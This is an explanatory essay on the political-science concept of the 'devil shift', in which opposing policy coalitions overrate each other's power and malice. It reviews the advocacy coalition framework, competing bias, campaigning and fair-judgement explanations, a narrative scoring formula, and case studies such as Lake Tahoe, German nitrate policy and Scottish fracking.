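# The devil shift: how opposing policy coalitions misjudge each other's power and motives

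## What the devil shift is and where the idea comes from

In political science, the devil shift is a misjudgement in which people in a policy conflict see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin coined the term in *The Devil Shift* (1987), and researchers have since used it mainly to explain why some policy disputes last for decades.

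Disputes over American public land illustrate the devil shift. The Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management manage much of the federal government's land, and both environmental groups and businesses that profit from the land press them for favourable decisions. In a 1981 study that Sabatier and colleagues cite, Paul Culhane found that each camp believed the other had captured the agencies, although both could not be right.

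Culhane's finding concerns who was winning, and people can think their opponents are winning without thinking ill of them. At Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, those who wanted to develop the land around the lake had been in intense conflict since the mid-1960s with those who wanted to preserve it. Sabatier and colleagues surveyed 200 people involved in land use and water quality policy there and found that respondents tended to doubt that their opponents had legitimate motives or behaved reasonably.

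### Subsystems, coalitions and layers of belief

The idea is part of the advocacy coalition framework, a theory Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s to explain how policy changes, or fails to change, over a decade or more. The framework is still in use. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a book edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible, updates it more than thirty years after it was conceived. Only a few of the framework's parts matter for the devil shift.

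A policy subsystem is the set of people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. The California water policy subsystem, for example, includes legislators, agency officials, lobbyists, specialist researchers and journalists, and the judges who repeatedly rule on the subject. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, argue that modern policy is too complicated for anyone to have much influence without specialising in a subject and territory. As a result, the same people face the same opponents year after year.

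Within a subsystem, actors who share core policy beliefs and coordinate to some degree form an advocacy coalition. They may draw up a plan and carry it out together, or just watch what an ally does and adjust. A subsystem usually has between two and five coalitions. Other people, called policy brokers, mainly want to limit the conflict and reach some reasonable solution. Weible and Nohrstedt stress in *The advocacy coalition framework* that researchers have to look at what a person does, because an employer alone does not show whether someone is a broker.

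In this theory, shared beliefs hold a coalition together, and they come in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty and equality, and markets and government. They apply across most subjects, and Sabatier traces them largely to childhood. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole subsystem and cover how serious the problem is, what causes it and whose welfare counts. Deep core beliefs don't fully determine policy core beliefs. A conservative who prefers markets nearly everywhere may accept a good deal of water pollution regulation because he thinks markets fail there. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme or conditions in one locality, and they change most easily.

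At Lake Tahoe, the coalitions are divided over whether to develop the land or preserve it, which is a question of policy core beliefs. Yet members of both might agree on a secondary matter, such as restricting building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Allies can also disagree with each other. In the dispute over marine protected areas off California, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed the protected areas but held different views about what had caused the problem. People who exaggerate their differences with the other coalition are liable to overlook possible agreements like the one on steep slopes.

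### Two claims in one definition

Sabatier and colleagues originally defined the devil shift as actors' tendency to see their opponents as "stronger and more 'evil' than they actually are". This definition contains two claims, one about power and one about motives, and either can be true without the other.

For the power dimension of the devil shift, *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015) uses Max Weber's definition of power as the opportunity, within a social relationship, to enforce one's own preference despite resistance. Actors who overestimate an opponent's power therefore overestimate how far that opponent can influence other actors and shape the decisions the process produces.

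The malice dimension is much more loosely defined, covering opponents' motives, conduct and beliefs. Sabatier added trust to it in 2007, when he described opponents as seeming "less trustworthy, more evil, and more powerful than they probably are". Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents*, a study of Swedish policy on wolves, bears and other large carnivores, describe people who exaggerate the differences between their own beliefs and their opponents' and who question their opponents' motives. Fischer and colleagues go further and treat overestimating the difference in beliefs as itself a judgement that the opponent is evil, which seems a stretch. A rancher might think that an environmentalist wants every cow off federal land when she wants a third of them off. He has misread her beliefs, but he may still think she is honest. Two surveys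 can therefore both report that people see their opponents as more "evil" than they are, even though the surveys measured quite different mistakes.

Sabatier and colleagues mention a case from the American Civil War that shows how a person can exaggerate an opponent's power without exaggerating his malice. The Union general George McClellan refused to attack Robert E. Lee because he was sure that Lee commanded a vastly superior force. He was wrong about Lee's strength but right that Lee meant to defeat him. In a policy dispute, a conservationist at Lake Tahoe might make the opposite mistake, judging correctly that the developers have the votes to block a limit on building but wrongly believing that they do not care what happens to the water. Finding out that they like the lake too would give her no reason to change her estimate of their votes.

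The distinction between exaggerated power and exaggerated malice matters because the evidence for malice is stronger. The Lake Tahoe survey clearly supported the claim about motives and conduct, but its results on power were mixed. Fischer and colleagues studied nine policy processes in Switzerland and also found less evidence of exaggerated power than of exaggerated malice.

Both claims depend on the words "than they actually are". A low opinion of one's opponents is not a devil shift if they deserve it. To show an error, a researcher must compare the perception with a baseline measure of the opponents' actual power or beliefs. In Davis and Davis's 1985 study of public land in Wyoming, economic users and environmentalists generally rated their opponents as stronger than most other members of the policy community rated them. The other members' judgement serves as the baseline, so the comparison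 is only as reliable as that judgement, and they may know less about an industry's influence than the people who keep losing to it. Motives are even harder to establish because nobody can observe them directly and people have reasons to describe their own favourably. Sabatier sensibly weakened the claim by changing the "actually" of 1987 to "probably" in 2007.

People also misjudge their own side. The term "angel shift" originally meant seeing one's own side as more virtuous than it is. In *Advocacy Coalitions' Diffuse and Discrete Emotion-Belief Expressions*, Scheetz, Fullerton and colleagues credit the term to a 2005 article by William Leach and Sabatier. They describe the angel shift as the way a coalition can hold together through compassion for its members or confidence in them, whereas the devil shift binds members through fear. Researchers who study policy narratives, the stories groups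 tell publicly about a dispute, use the term differently. They say a group shows an angel shift when it emphasizes its own side as hero more than its opponents as villains, whether or not it misjudges either side.

The two shifts need not rise and fall together. Fullerton, Durnová and Weible (2025), in *Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates*, analysed public statements from a dispute over banning gender-affirming care in Arkansas. Coalitions tended to ascribe more negative emotions to their opponents, but they ascribed positive and negative emotions to their allies about equally often. These statements may not match what the speakers privately thought.

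### Why an error about opponents matters

Sabatier and colleagues came to the subject through a problem in rational choice theory. Critics had already seriously weakened strict theories of rationality, which assume that political actors have perfect information and an unlimited ability to calculate. But more modest theories, in which people have limited attention and weigh only a few options, still assumed that people get reasonably accurate information about the consequences that matter most. In politics, those consequences depend heavily on what opponents want and can do, so someone who misjudges both is choosing a strategy based on bad information, however carefully she reasons.

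They argue that you need to know an opponent's goals to decide whether to fight at all, because effort spent against someone who does not threaten your interests is wasted. You also need to know the opponent's resources, and your own, to commit enough effort to win without wasting any.

A coalition that overrates its opponents' power may spend more money and staff time than it needs to win, or it may do as McClellan did and decline a contest it could have won. A coalition that overrates its opponents' malice, by contrast, is more likely to refuse a bargain that would have left both sides better off. Fischer and colleagues argue that mistrust hardens the boundaries between coalitions and hampers compromise, and that actors who cannot assess their adversaries choose the wrong negotiating strategy. Nilsson and colleagues add that policy made under such conditions is less likely to seem legitimate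 to all parties.

When the 1987 paper appeared, it was far from obvious that people mostly erred by exaggerating their opponents. Sabatier and colleagues list many cases of the opposite. Most of the governments and commanders in the First World War badly underestimated their enemies, as did Japan in the Second. Thomas Dewey did not campaign seriously in the 1948 presidential election because he thought Harry Truman had so little chance of winning. Research on public opinion found that conservatives thought liberals were more liberal than they were, while liberals thought conservatives were *less* conservative than they were. Both groups placed their opponents' beliefs too far to the left, so liberals were not exaggerating how conservative the other side was.

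Studies of lobbyists also had mixed results. A 1963 study found that Washington lobbyists generally considered themselves more successful than their opponents, but when asked to name the most successful lobbyist, they tended to pick their most recent opponent. A 1962 study found that lobbyists often rated themselves the weaker side. Sabatier and his co-authors judged that interest groups more generally overestimate their opponents, and they proposed the devil shift to explain this tendency, knowing it had exceptions.

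As the advocacy coalition framework grew, the devil shift was also used to explain how coalitions stay together. Any coalition has a free-rider problem, since each member would like the others to do the work, and Sabatier suggests that the devil shift helps to solve it. Members who believe they face a strong and malicious enemy expect a defeat to be terrible, so cooperation with allies looks worth the trouble, and contact with the enemy looks pointless or worse. Weible and Nohrstedt describe such members as overestimating the harm of inaction. This was still conjecture in 2007, when Sabatier noted that no empirical study had investigated it. But it complicates the original complaint that the devil shift is wasteful, because the mistake that spoils a coalition's strategy may also help to keep the coalition in existence.

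### Three views and where they part

There are three competing explanations for why coalitions describe their opponents as powerful and evil. According to the bias view, people sincerely misperceive their opponents because their beliefs filter what they notice and because they remember defeats longer than victories. According to the campaigning view, groups exaggerate the enemy because this rallies their members, whatever their leaders privately think. According to the fair-judgement view, opponents often are about as strong and hostile as coalitions say, so there is little error to explain.

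These explanations can all be true at once, since a group might exaggerate in its fundraising letters, half believe what it wrote, and still have a dangerous opponent. But they lead to different predictions, which evidence can help test.

One such matter is whether coalitions exaggerate their opponents' power. If the bias view is right, they should do so even in a confidential interview, where there is nobody to rally. If the campaigning view is right, leaders should tell a researcher something different from what they tell their members. If the fair-judgement view is right, most of the exaggeration should disappear when measured against a good baseline. Whether coalitions exaggerate their opponents' malice needs separate evidence, for the reasons given above, and the answer may well be different.

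The views also differ on whether contact between opponents helps. Many governments have set up collaborative venues, standing forums where opponents meet to negotiate or decide together. In Sweden, for example, politicians and representatives of interest organisations sit together on regional wildlife committees. If opponents sincerely misperceive each other, regular meetings could correct this. Meetings should help less when a group needs an enemy to keep its members, and if opponents really are hostile, getting to know each other better might only confirm it.

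Sabatier uses "shock" for a disaster, a recession or a change of government that draws public attention to a subsystem and can redistribute resources within it. One of his examples is the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara. Some shocks are also contested events, in which the coalitions dispute the cause, the seriousness or the policy lesson. On the bias view, such an event should make the devil shift worse, because each side will interpret the same facts through its own beliefs and take the other side's interpretation as further proof of bad faith. The event also gives campaigners new material. But a shock can also shift real power from one coalition to another. An actor who rates her opponents as stronger after the event may be misjudging them more than before, or she may have noticed that they now have more allies in office.

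## The view that it is a bias of perception

On the bias view, people can exaggerate their opponents' power and malice even when they are honestly trying to judge them. Weible and Nohrstedt start from the idea that people have limited attention and so rely on their existing beliefs as a shortcut. Sabatier and his successors combine this idea with several claims from psychology. One explains why opponents look powerful, and the rest mostly explain why they look malicious.

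### Why opponents look strong

The argument about power begins with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Many people, for example, refuse a coin toss that would win or lose them $100. Sabatier infers that people also remember defeats better than victories. Suppose a planning board has made 20 rulings in a dispute between environmentalists and developers, ten for each side. If each group remembers eight of its defeats but only five of its victories, each will think the other wins more than 60 per cent of the time.

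Fischer and colleagues add that most political actors lose more often than they win, so they are often confronted with the limits of their own influence. Both sides can lose often where change is difficult. In the United States, a major reform has to get past many officials and bodies that can block it, so both coalitions may see most of their proposals fail. If each blames the other for failures caused more by the rules of the legislature, both will overrate their opponents. Without some such mistake, frequent defeat does not support the bias view, because a group that keeps losing to a strong opponent and remembers this accurately has judged that opponent correctly.

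It is also uncertain whether minding losses more makes people remember them better. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) concludes that bad events have more power than good ones in everyday life, close relationships and learning, and that people process bad information more thoroughly. That makes it plausible that people remember defeats better. But *Effects of Event Valence on Long-Term Memory for Two Baseball Championship Games* found the opposite. In 2008, 1,563 fans answered questions about two decisive games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, one won by each team. Fans remembered the game their team had won more accurately and vividly, and they had gone over it in their minds more often.

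If lobbyists remember wins and losses as baseball fans do, Sabatier has the memory effect backwards, but they may not. A fan can stop thinking about a lost game, whereas a rancher who has lost a grazing permit has to deal with the loss every spring. This is a guess, but sports fans may remember victories better because they think about them more often, and people in politics may remember defeats better for the same reason.

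The effect of a defeat may also wear off. According to *Asymmetrical Effects of Positive and Negative Events* (1991), people react strongly and rapidly to negative events, then play them down and may even erase their impact. If so, opponents should look strongest just after they have won. This would fit the 1963 study, in which Washington lobbyists tended to name their latest opponent as the most successful lobbyist. It is harder to reconcile with a fear that lasts for decades, unless new defeats keep renewing it.

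Loss aversion might matter more before a contest than after it. *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, by Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, reports two studies in which people expected gambling losses to affect them more than equal gains, but the losses had less emotional impact than they had predicted. They underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away. A coalition could likewise dread a defeat that it would get over fairly quickly. This dread would make its members work harder, but they could feel it without believing that the opponent was likely to defeat them.

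Some coalitions probably feel defeat more keenly than others. *Psychologists reveal the "opposer's loss effect"* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which people who had chosen a side mainly because they disliked the alternative reacted worse when they lost. The fishers who united against California's marine protected areas seem likely to react this way. Feeling a loss badly could lead a coalition to overrate the opponents who caused it, but the two are not the same.

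### Why opponents look malicious

The 1987 paper's argument about malice, as Fischer and colleagues summarise it, starts from the claim that people find it difficult to think well of both themselves and their opponents. This claim comes from theories of cognitive balance and dissonance, which hold that people find inconsistent attitudes uncomfortable and adjust one of them to fit.

A woman who has campaigned for 15 years to protect Lake Tahoe might think of herself as fair and well informed. A developer has read the same reports and wants to build. If he is fair and well informed too, the question may be closer than she has been telling people, or she may be wrong. She would be more comfortable deciding that he only cares about money. She need not be vain to think this way. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that people are more strongly motivated to avoid a bad view of themselves than to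 pursue a good one, and she would think very badly of herself if she believed she had wasted 15 years.

Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) give the example of the American debate over affirmative action in universities, quoting the sociologist Lawrence Bobo's observation that supporters tended to see opponents as reactionaries out to limit minorities' access to education. Opponents, who presented themselves as defenders of colour-blind American values, tended to see supporters as willing to sacrifice standards and fairness. People who think they are simply defending fairness will struggle to find a decent reason for disagreeing with them.

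Sabatier argues that people filter evidence through their existing beliefs, screening out information that conflicts with them and accepting information that agrees, so members of different coalitions can read the same report in very different ways. This explains why two sides disagree about the water quality of a lake, but not why they think badly of each other. *according to my professor, anyway* (2008), a post by one of Sabatier's students on the blog From the archives, recounts his teaching on that question. It describes people who read ten statements against their own position and later recall seven or eight. Because they sincerely underrate the evidence on the other side, they come to think that anyone who draws conclusions from it must be exaggerating or lying. The numbers are a classroom illustration and not evidence, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

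The two sides may also be reasoning from different ideas of what is right. Sabatier distinguishes people who think acting rightly means following the rules from people who think it means bringing about good results. An official may refuse a permit because the law forbids the building, while the applicant keeps pointing out that the building would harm nobody. Because neither addresses the other's point, each may think the other is being evasive.

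The last mechanism arises because policy is binding, which often lets the winners of a dispute make the losers bear the policy's burdens. Fischer and colleagues argue that this further damages the losers' view of the winners' beliefs and motives. If a conservation group gets a rancher's permit cancelled, for example, he knows what the group did but much less about why, and he may infer that it wanted to hurt him.

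Bargaining experiments support the claim that people infer character from harm. *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* reports that negotiators' behaviour depended heavily on their bargaining positions, but their counterparts mainly attributed it to personality traits such as cooperativeness and agreeableness. They did so partly because they knew too little about the negotiators' situations to allow for them. Similarly, the rancher may not know that the group's lawyer had to ask for full cancellation because the statute offered nothing milder.

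The case for a bias about motives has several independent supports, but the case for a bias about power depends largely on a claim about memory that the baseball study contradicts. If these mechanisms explain the devil shift, surveys should find that opponents exaggerate each other's malice more often than each other's power.

### Beliefs or belonging

In a rival account, the content of people's beliefs matters much less. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) set out what became known as social identity theory. As Nilsson and colleagues explain it, people sort the world into groups, identify with one, compare it with the others and try to set it apart, because belonging to a superior group is good for their self-esteem. They therefore tend to treat outsiders unfairly. They also see outsiders as more alike than they are, so they can come to judge all developers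 by one who was rude.

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from experiments described in FORRT's teaching text *Minimal Group Effect*. Researchers assigned participants to groups at random but told them the groups were based on their answers to an earlier task. Nobody knew who else was in which group. Participants then divided money among anonymous others, and some of the options gave their own group less money than it could have had but put it further ahead of the other group. Participants favoured their own group, although the two groups had no history and no disagreement.

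These experiments show that belonging to a group can be enough to produce favouritism, but not that it is enough to produce a devil shift, since people can give a stranger less money without thinking him malicious. Social identity theory also explains exaggerated malice more easily than exaggerated power. People who want their group to look superior have an obvious reason to think outsiders less honest, but not to think them stronger. Perhaps they exaggerate their opponents' strength to excuse past defeats, but that is an additional assumption.

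A hunter who thinks Sweden should protect its wolves more strictly would help to show whether the bias comes from people's beliefs or from belonging to a group. If it comes from beliefs, she should judge conservationists fairly and misjudge her fellow hunters, who disagree with her about wolves. If it comes from belonging, she should misjudge the conservationists, however much she agrees with them. A bias that comes from beliefs should also fade once the two sides no longer disagree about anything important, whereas one that comes from belonging could last for as long as people still thought of themselves as hunters or conservationists.

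Some evidence suggests that the bias comes from beliefs rather than group identity. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, Chambers, Baron and Inman found that partisans in the debates over abortion and national politics exaggerated their differences with the other side. The partisans perceived the most disagreement on the values most central to their own ideology, and much less on the values central to their opponents'. If one partisan cares most about personal freedom and an opponent cares most about tradition, the first will tend to underestimate how much the second cares about freedom, and the second will tend to underestimate how much the first cares about tradition. Random membership of a Kandinsky group cannot explain a pattern that depends on what people care about. A defender of the identity account could reply that partisans also use central values to recognise their own side,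 which is difficult to rule out.

In practice, the effects of beliefs and identity are hard to separate. People who campaign together for years come to feel that they belong together, and that feeling may lead them to agree. Nilsson and colleagues tried to separate the two in their Swedish survey and found beliefs the stronger predictor in seven of twelve comparisons, a narrow margin. They measured only perceptions of power.

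### The vicious circle

Neither account explains why people who misjudge their opponents don't discover the error, even after facing them for 20 years. The answer in the literature is that people who believe their opponents are malicious trust them less and so avoid them. They then rarely see anything that would change their minds. Fischer and colleagues call this a vicious cycle, in which conflict and misperception reinforce each other.

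There is some evidence for each link. Fischer and colleagues cite a study by Leach and Sabatier of partnerships that managed local watersheds in California and Washington between 1999 and 2003. It found more trust between people where the devil shift was absent. Distrust could equally have come first and produced the devil shift, as would sometimes happen if the circular account is right.

Sabatier suggests that people under a devil shift turn to their allies. Those allies have the same filters, so the people they talk to most are the least likely to correct them. Weible and Nohrstedt expect coalitions to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate. When there is little conflict, people have more pressing things to attend to, and when there is a great deal, they are too busy defending their positions and rebutting the other side's claims. Coalitions should therefore rarely learn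 from each other in the worst disputes, where they most need to.

The last step in the argument is that contact would correct the error. Thompson and Hastie, in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators arrived expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. During the negotiation they learned that both could gain. People who never meet have no chance to learn this. But unlike negotiators, some coalition members may not want a deal.

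Misperception can also change how an opponent behaves. *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* lists self-confirming consequences among the processes behind its results. If a conservationist decides that a developer is uncooperative, she may sue him when she could have telephoned. He then stops returning her calls, and she takes this as proof that she was right. Mistakes about how the other side sees one's own side may also contribute. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, link such mistakes to harsh judgements of the other group.

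A mistaken judgement of an opponent can become accurate over time, which makes it hard to choose between the bias view and the fair-judgement view. After ten years of lawsuits, a developer may really be as hostile as a conservationist first wrongly supposed. A survey taken then would find little or no error, even though an error had started the quarrel.

Some old disputes calm down, so the circle must sometimes stop. Sabatier concedes that the framework's account of individual psychology is suited to explaining how conflict escalates and continues, but needs modifying to explain how it eases. He looks for part of the answer in political institutions. In Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands, where major changes need broad consent, coalitions have a reason to share information with opponents and limit the devil shift. American coalitions have a similar reason when a reform needs more than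 a bare majority.

### A toy model of escalation

A simple model illustrates how misjudging power could make a dispute grow when it would otherwise have died down. Its numbers are invented, so it is not evidence that this happens.

Two coalitions take turns responding to each other, and each one's strength is what it spends. Each overestimates the other's strength by a fraction *d* and spends *k* times the strength it perceives. If one coalition spends 100, the other perceives 100(1 + *d*) and spends 100*k*(1 + *d*). Each response is therefore *k*(1 + *d*) times the spending before it, so spending grows only if *k*(1 + *d*) is greater than 1.

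Let *k* be 0.9, so that each side is content to spend slightly less than it thinks the other is spending. If both see accurately, *d* is 0. The first coalition spends 100, the second replies with 90, and the first then spends 81. After five full exchanges, with each side replying once per exchange, the first coalition spends only about 35, so the contest is dying down.

If each side overrates the other by 30 per cent, so that *d* is 0.3, the second coalition sees the first's spending of 100 as 130 and spends 117. The first sees that as about 152 and spends about 137. Spending therefore grows by about 37 per cent in each full exchange (1.17 × 1.17 ≈ 1.37), and after five exchanges the original 100 has become about 480, although neither side wanted to outspend the other. With *k* at 0.9, spending grows only if *d* exceeds about 0.11, so it still shrinks when each side overrates the other by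 10 per cent but grows when each does so by 12 per cent.

Spending can grow even if only one coalition misjudges its opponent. If it overrates the opponent by 30 per cent and the opponent sees accurately, spending grows by about 5 per cent per full exchange (0.9 × 0.9 × 1.3 is about 1.05). The accurate coalition is responding to money that the other side has really spent, so it would be right to say that the threat was growing, although the growth began with the other side's mistake.

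However, escalation does not prove that anyone is mistaken. Two coalitions that judge each other's spending accurately, but each choose to spend 1.17 times what the other spends, will follow the same path as the pair with *k* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.3. An observer who knew only their budgets could not tell the two pairs apart. The model also leaves out that real groups run out of money and that some decline to fight an opponent that seems overwhelming, as McClellan did.

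The model depends mainly on how coalitions judge each other's power. A coalition that thinks its opponents are wicked but judges their strength correctly has a *d* of 0, and with *k* at 0.9 its contest dies down. Perceived malice could still matter if it raised *k*, since people may spend more to avoid losing to opponents they expect to treat them badly, but that is a separate assumption that needs its own evidence. Fischer and colleagues found no significant average exaggeration of opponents' power in any of their nine Swiss processes, so mistrust between coalitions is not by itself a sign that this kind of spiral is under way.

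## The view that it is a way of campaigning

On the campaigning view, groups describe their opponents as powerful and wicked because doing so helps them win. Suppose a group that opposes a mine is writing to its members. It could explain that its hydrologist and the company's disagree about the risk to groundwater, or it could write that the company has bought the regulator and will poison the river. The second letter will probably raise more money, and the group's director can see this whether or not she believes its claims.

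### What a group gains from a villain

A villain gives a coalition's members someone to blame and a reason to act. *Shaping the Scope of Conflict in Scotland's Fracking Debate* (Stephan, 2019) describes the devil shift as a way to name and shame opponents, rally supporters and demoralise the other side. Fear of a terrible defeat makes members more willing to give money, which helps with the free-rider problem. Telling opponents that they are powerful seems unlikely to demoralise them, so that purpose must depend on calling them wicked.

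A villain can also draw in bystanders. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a political conflict depends heavily on who joins it. When few people follow an issue, established lobbies tend to get their way and policy stays as it is, so the losing side has a reason to involve outsiders. For example, few people have a view on fertiliser rules, but many will care if they hear that factory farms are contaminating their drinking water.

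The evidence that villains persuade people is mixed. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people read stories about policy. In Michael Jones's experiments on climate change, much of the persuasive effect came from the hero. The more readers liked the hero, the more likely they were to believe that climate change was real and to support the story's solution. Another study found that blaming a problem on someone's deliberate action moved opinion towards the narrator's position, at least in the short term. If bystanders respond mainly to heroes, villains may be more useful for rallying members who already agree. But these experiments concerned opinions, and a fundraising letter about a villain may raise money without changing anyone's mind.

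### From a belief to a feature of texts

The experiments belong to the narrative policy framework, a theory of how stories affect policymaking. Jones and Mark McBeth named it in 2010, after policy scholars had disagreed about method for a decade. Some held that people understand policy through stories whose meaning depends on context, while others wanted clear hypotheses that evidence could refute. The framework's founders tried to satisfy both groups by treating stories as important and counting what was in them.

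They define a policy narrative as a text that refers to a public policy and has at least one character. Typically a villain does harm, a victim suffers it and a hero promises to put it right. A full narrative also has a setting, a plot and a moral, which is usually the policy the narrator wants. These parts recur across subjects, so researchers can compare a dispute about wind turbines with one about schools.

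Shanahan and colleagues borrowed the devil shift from the advocacy coalition framework but changed what it meant. They compare how much a narrator casts opponents as villains with how much he casts himself as a hero, and they treat this as a strategy for influencing policy. This change makes research much easier because researchers can study public press releases instead of asking people to fill in questionnaires.

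But the new definition leaves out the original words "than they actually are". If a group calls a factory owner a villain, a researcher coding the text records a villain whether or not the factory has poisoned a river. Studies of texts can therefore report a devil shift even when the group has judged its opponents accurately.

### The score

Stephan gives the formula that most of these researchers use, citing a 2013 study by Shanahan and three co-authors of a proposed wind farm off Cape Cod in Massachusetts:

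score = (heroes − villains) / (heroes + villains)

Here "heroes" is the number of times a group casts its own side as the hero, and "villains" is the number of times it casts its opponents as villains. The score runs from −1, when a group mentions only villains, to +1, when it mentions only heroes. A negative score counts as a devil shift and a positive score as an angel shift. If a group's press releases contain 12 heroes and 28 villains, its score is (12 − 28) / (12 + 28) = −0.40.

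The score depends only on the balance between heroes and villains, so a group with 3 heroes and 7 villains also gets −0.40. If the group with 28 villains praised itself 28 times instead of 12, its score would rise to 0, even though it criticized its opponents just as often.

The result can also depend on how a researcher combines documents. Suppose the group spreads its 12 heroes and 28 villains over 11 press releases, with all 28 villains and 2 heroes in one long release and one hero in each of ten short ones. The long release scores about −0.87 and each short one scores +1, so the average is about +0.83. A researcher who pools the heroes and villains from all the releases will find a devil shift, while one who averages the releases' scores will find a strong angel shift. This is a particular problem with tweets, which rarely have room for more than one or two heroes or villains.

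### Why losers should use it more

The framework's founders expected losing coalitions to use the devil shift and winning coalitions to use the angel shift. A losing coalition needs new allies, so it tells a story of decline in which villains are hurting more and more people. A winning coalition wants bystanders to stay out of the conflict, so it presents itself as a hero who has everything under control.

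The Cape Cod study fitted this expectation. Shanahan and colleagues classed the coalition in favour of the turbines as the winner, and report that it moved from a devil shift to an angel shift during the dispute. When describing costs and benefits, the losing coalition said 88 per cent of the time that the costs fell on many people and the benefits went to a few, compared with 46 per cent for the winners.

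Even if losers use the devil shift more, this does not prove that they do it as a tactic. If people remember defeats better than victories, as the bias view holds, losers should sincerely think their opponents are stronger and will probably describe them that way in writing. Better evidence for the campaigning view would be a group that told different audiences different stories at the same time.

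### Tests in Germany, Scotland and elsewhere

One of the most detailed tests is *Public contestation over agricultural pollution* (Schaub, 2021), a study of the German dispute over nitrate from 2010 to 2020. Nitrate pollutes water when farmers use too much manure and fertiliser. Environmental groups, water associations and the Green Party wanted stricter fertiliser rules, while farmers' associations and several other parties opposed them. Schaub used newspaper articles to identify 31 organisations that regularly took part, and collected 554 of their press releases. He left government bodies out of his analysis of heroes and villains because a preliminary check suggested that they mostly presented themselves as successful problem-solvers, whichever side they were on.

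Germany had exceeded the European Union's limits on nitrate, and in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled against it. In July 2019 the European Commission threatened a second case, which could have led to fines of up to €850,000 a day. These actions greatly improved the reformers' chances, so Schaub could check whether each coalition changed its story in response.

Both coalitions used more villains than heroes in every period, so neither showed the angel shift expected of a winner. But the strength of the devil shift changed with each side's prospects. The reformers used it significantly more than the farmers' side between mid-2014 and mid-2019, then became less hostile as their prospects improved. The farmers' side became more hostile from 2017, as stricter rules grew more likely. It had also grown more hostile before then, while it still had the advantage, which Schaub had not expected. However,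 he had only five of its press releases from before July 2014, so its early trend is uncertain.

Campaigners would be expected to change how they portray villains in this way as the odds change, but so would sincere people. A farmer who thinks new rules will ruin him had more reason to be angry in 2019 than in 2012.

The choice of victims looks more calculated. The Greens presented small farmers as victims of the government, which had delayed reform so long that farmers would now have to change their methods suddenly. The farmers' side presented them as victims of the reform itself. The Free Democrats, a party that favours free markets, had published no press releases on nitrate before 2019. They took up the farmers' cause that October, when thousands of farmers were protesting, so it seems unlikely that they were acting on a long-held concern about fertiliser rules.

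Stephan studied another case in which the two sides' chances reversed, the Scottish dispute over fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing rock deep underground. The Scottish government cautiously supported fracking at first, but in 2017 it announced a permanent moratorium. Stephan coded 226 newspaper articles from 2011 to 2017 and found that campaigners on both sides mostly used negative characters. Schaub lists this study among those that found no link between a coalition's chances and its choice of strategy. Stephan argues that once a dispute is well known, neither side can quieten it, so both keep trying to recruit supporters.

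Stephan's method may explain some of the negativity. Besides villains, he counted a milder category of "opponents", which included the Scottish government when campaigners urged it to ban fracking. Journalists also chose which statements to print, and they may prefer angrier ones.

Shanahan and colleagues describe results elsewhere as "inconsistent". In Swiss debates about schools, the winning coalition used the angel shift more than the losing one, but in a dispute over water in Jakarta, the winners used the devil shift. Studies of fracking in New York and of environmental disputes in Colorado found no significant link with winning or losing.

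Some of the inconsistency may come from how researchers decide who is losing. Several early studies relied on what groups wrote about themselves, and Stephan warns that groups may misrepresent their influence. A group that wants donations has a reason to say it is losing. If its appeal for money also attacks a villain, the researcher will count it as a losing group that uses the devil shift, even if it is winning.

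Stephan cites a 2018 study of fracking disputes in New York municipalities in which this choice changed the result. When Gottlieb, Oehninger and Arnold classified groups as winners or losers by how the groups portrayed themselves, losers used the devil shift and winners the angel shift. When they classified the same groups by the policy outcome, both used the devil shift. The most consistent difference was between opponents of fracking, who used the devil shift, and supporters, who used the angel shift. Perhaps people who warn of a danger need someone to blame for it, while people who promise jobs and cheap gas do not. That would also fit the German case, where both sides warned of harm, one to drinking water and the other to farms.

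### Wicked opponents who are weak

A villain can be weak, so counting villains tells us little about the power dimension of the devil shift. Stephan notes that researchers have found perceived power hard to measure in texts, and the usual score leaves it out.

Merry (2019), in *Angels versus Devils*, measured portrayals of power as well as malice. She analysed e-mails and press releases from two gun control and two gun rights organisations in the United States, and recorded separately whether they portrayed each character as good or evil and as strong or weak. Some texts portrayed opponents as strong and evil, but groups more often glorified their own side. They sometimes described their own side as good but weak, which Merry calls the "angel in distress", or their opponents as evil but weak, which she calls the "devil diminished".

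Merry's earlier study, *Constructing Policy Narratives in 140 Characters or Less* (2016), covered nearly 10,000 tweets by the Brady Campaign, a gun control group, and the National Rifle Association. According to Shanahan and colleagues, both organisations' tweets leaned towards the angel shift on average. That average could hide a smaller number of very hostile messages. Still, the two studies count against any simple claim that groups in a bitter dispute talk mainly about how terrible their enemies are.

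The "devil diminished" makes sense as a campaigning tactic. Donors may give money to fight a wicked enemy but withhold it if the enemy seems certain to win. A campaigner will therefore sometimes want to exaggerate her opponents' strength and sometimes to play it down, but she seldom has a reason to make them sound nicer. The campaigning view therefore gives more reason to expect campaigners to exaggerate their opponents' malice than their power.

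Merry also found that the portrayals varied significantly with the purpose of the communication. This supports the campaigning view better than the German results do, because an organisation's beliefs about its opponents presumably don't change between an e-mail to supporters and a press release sent the same week.

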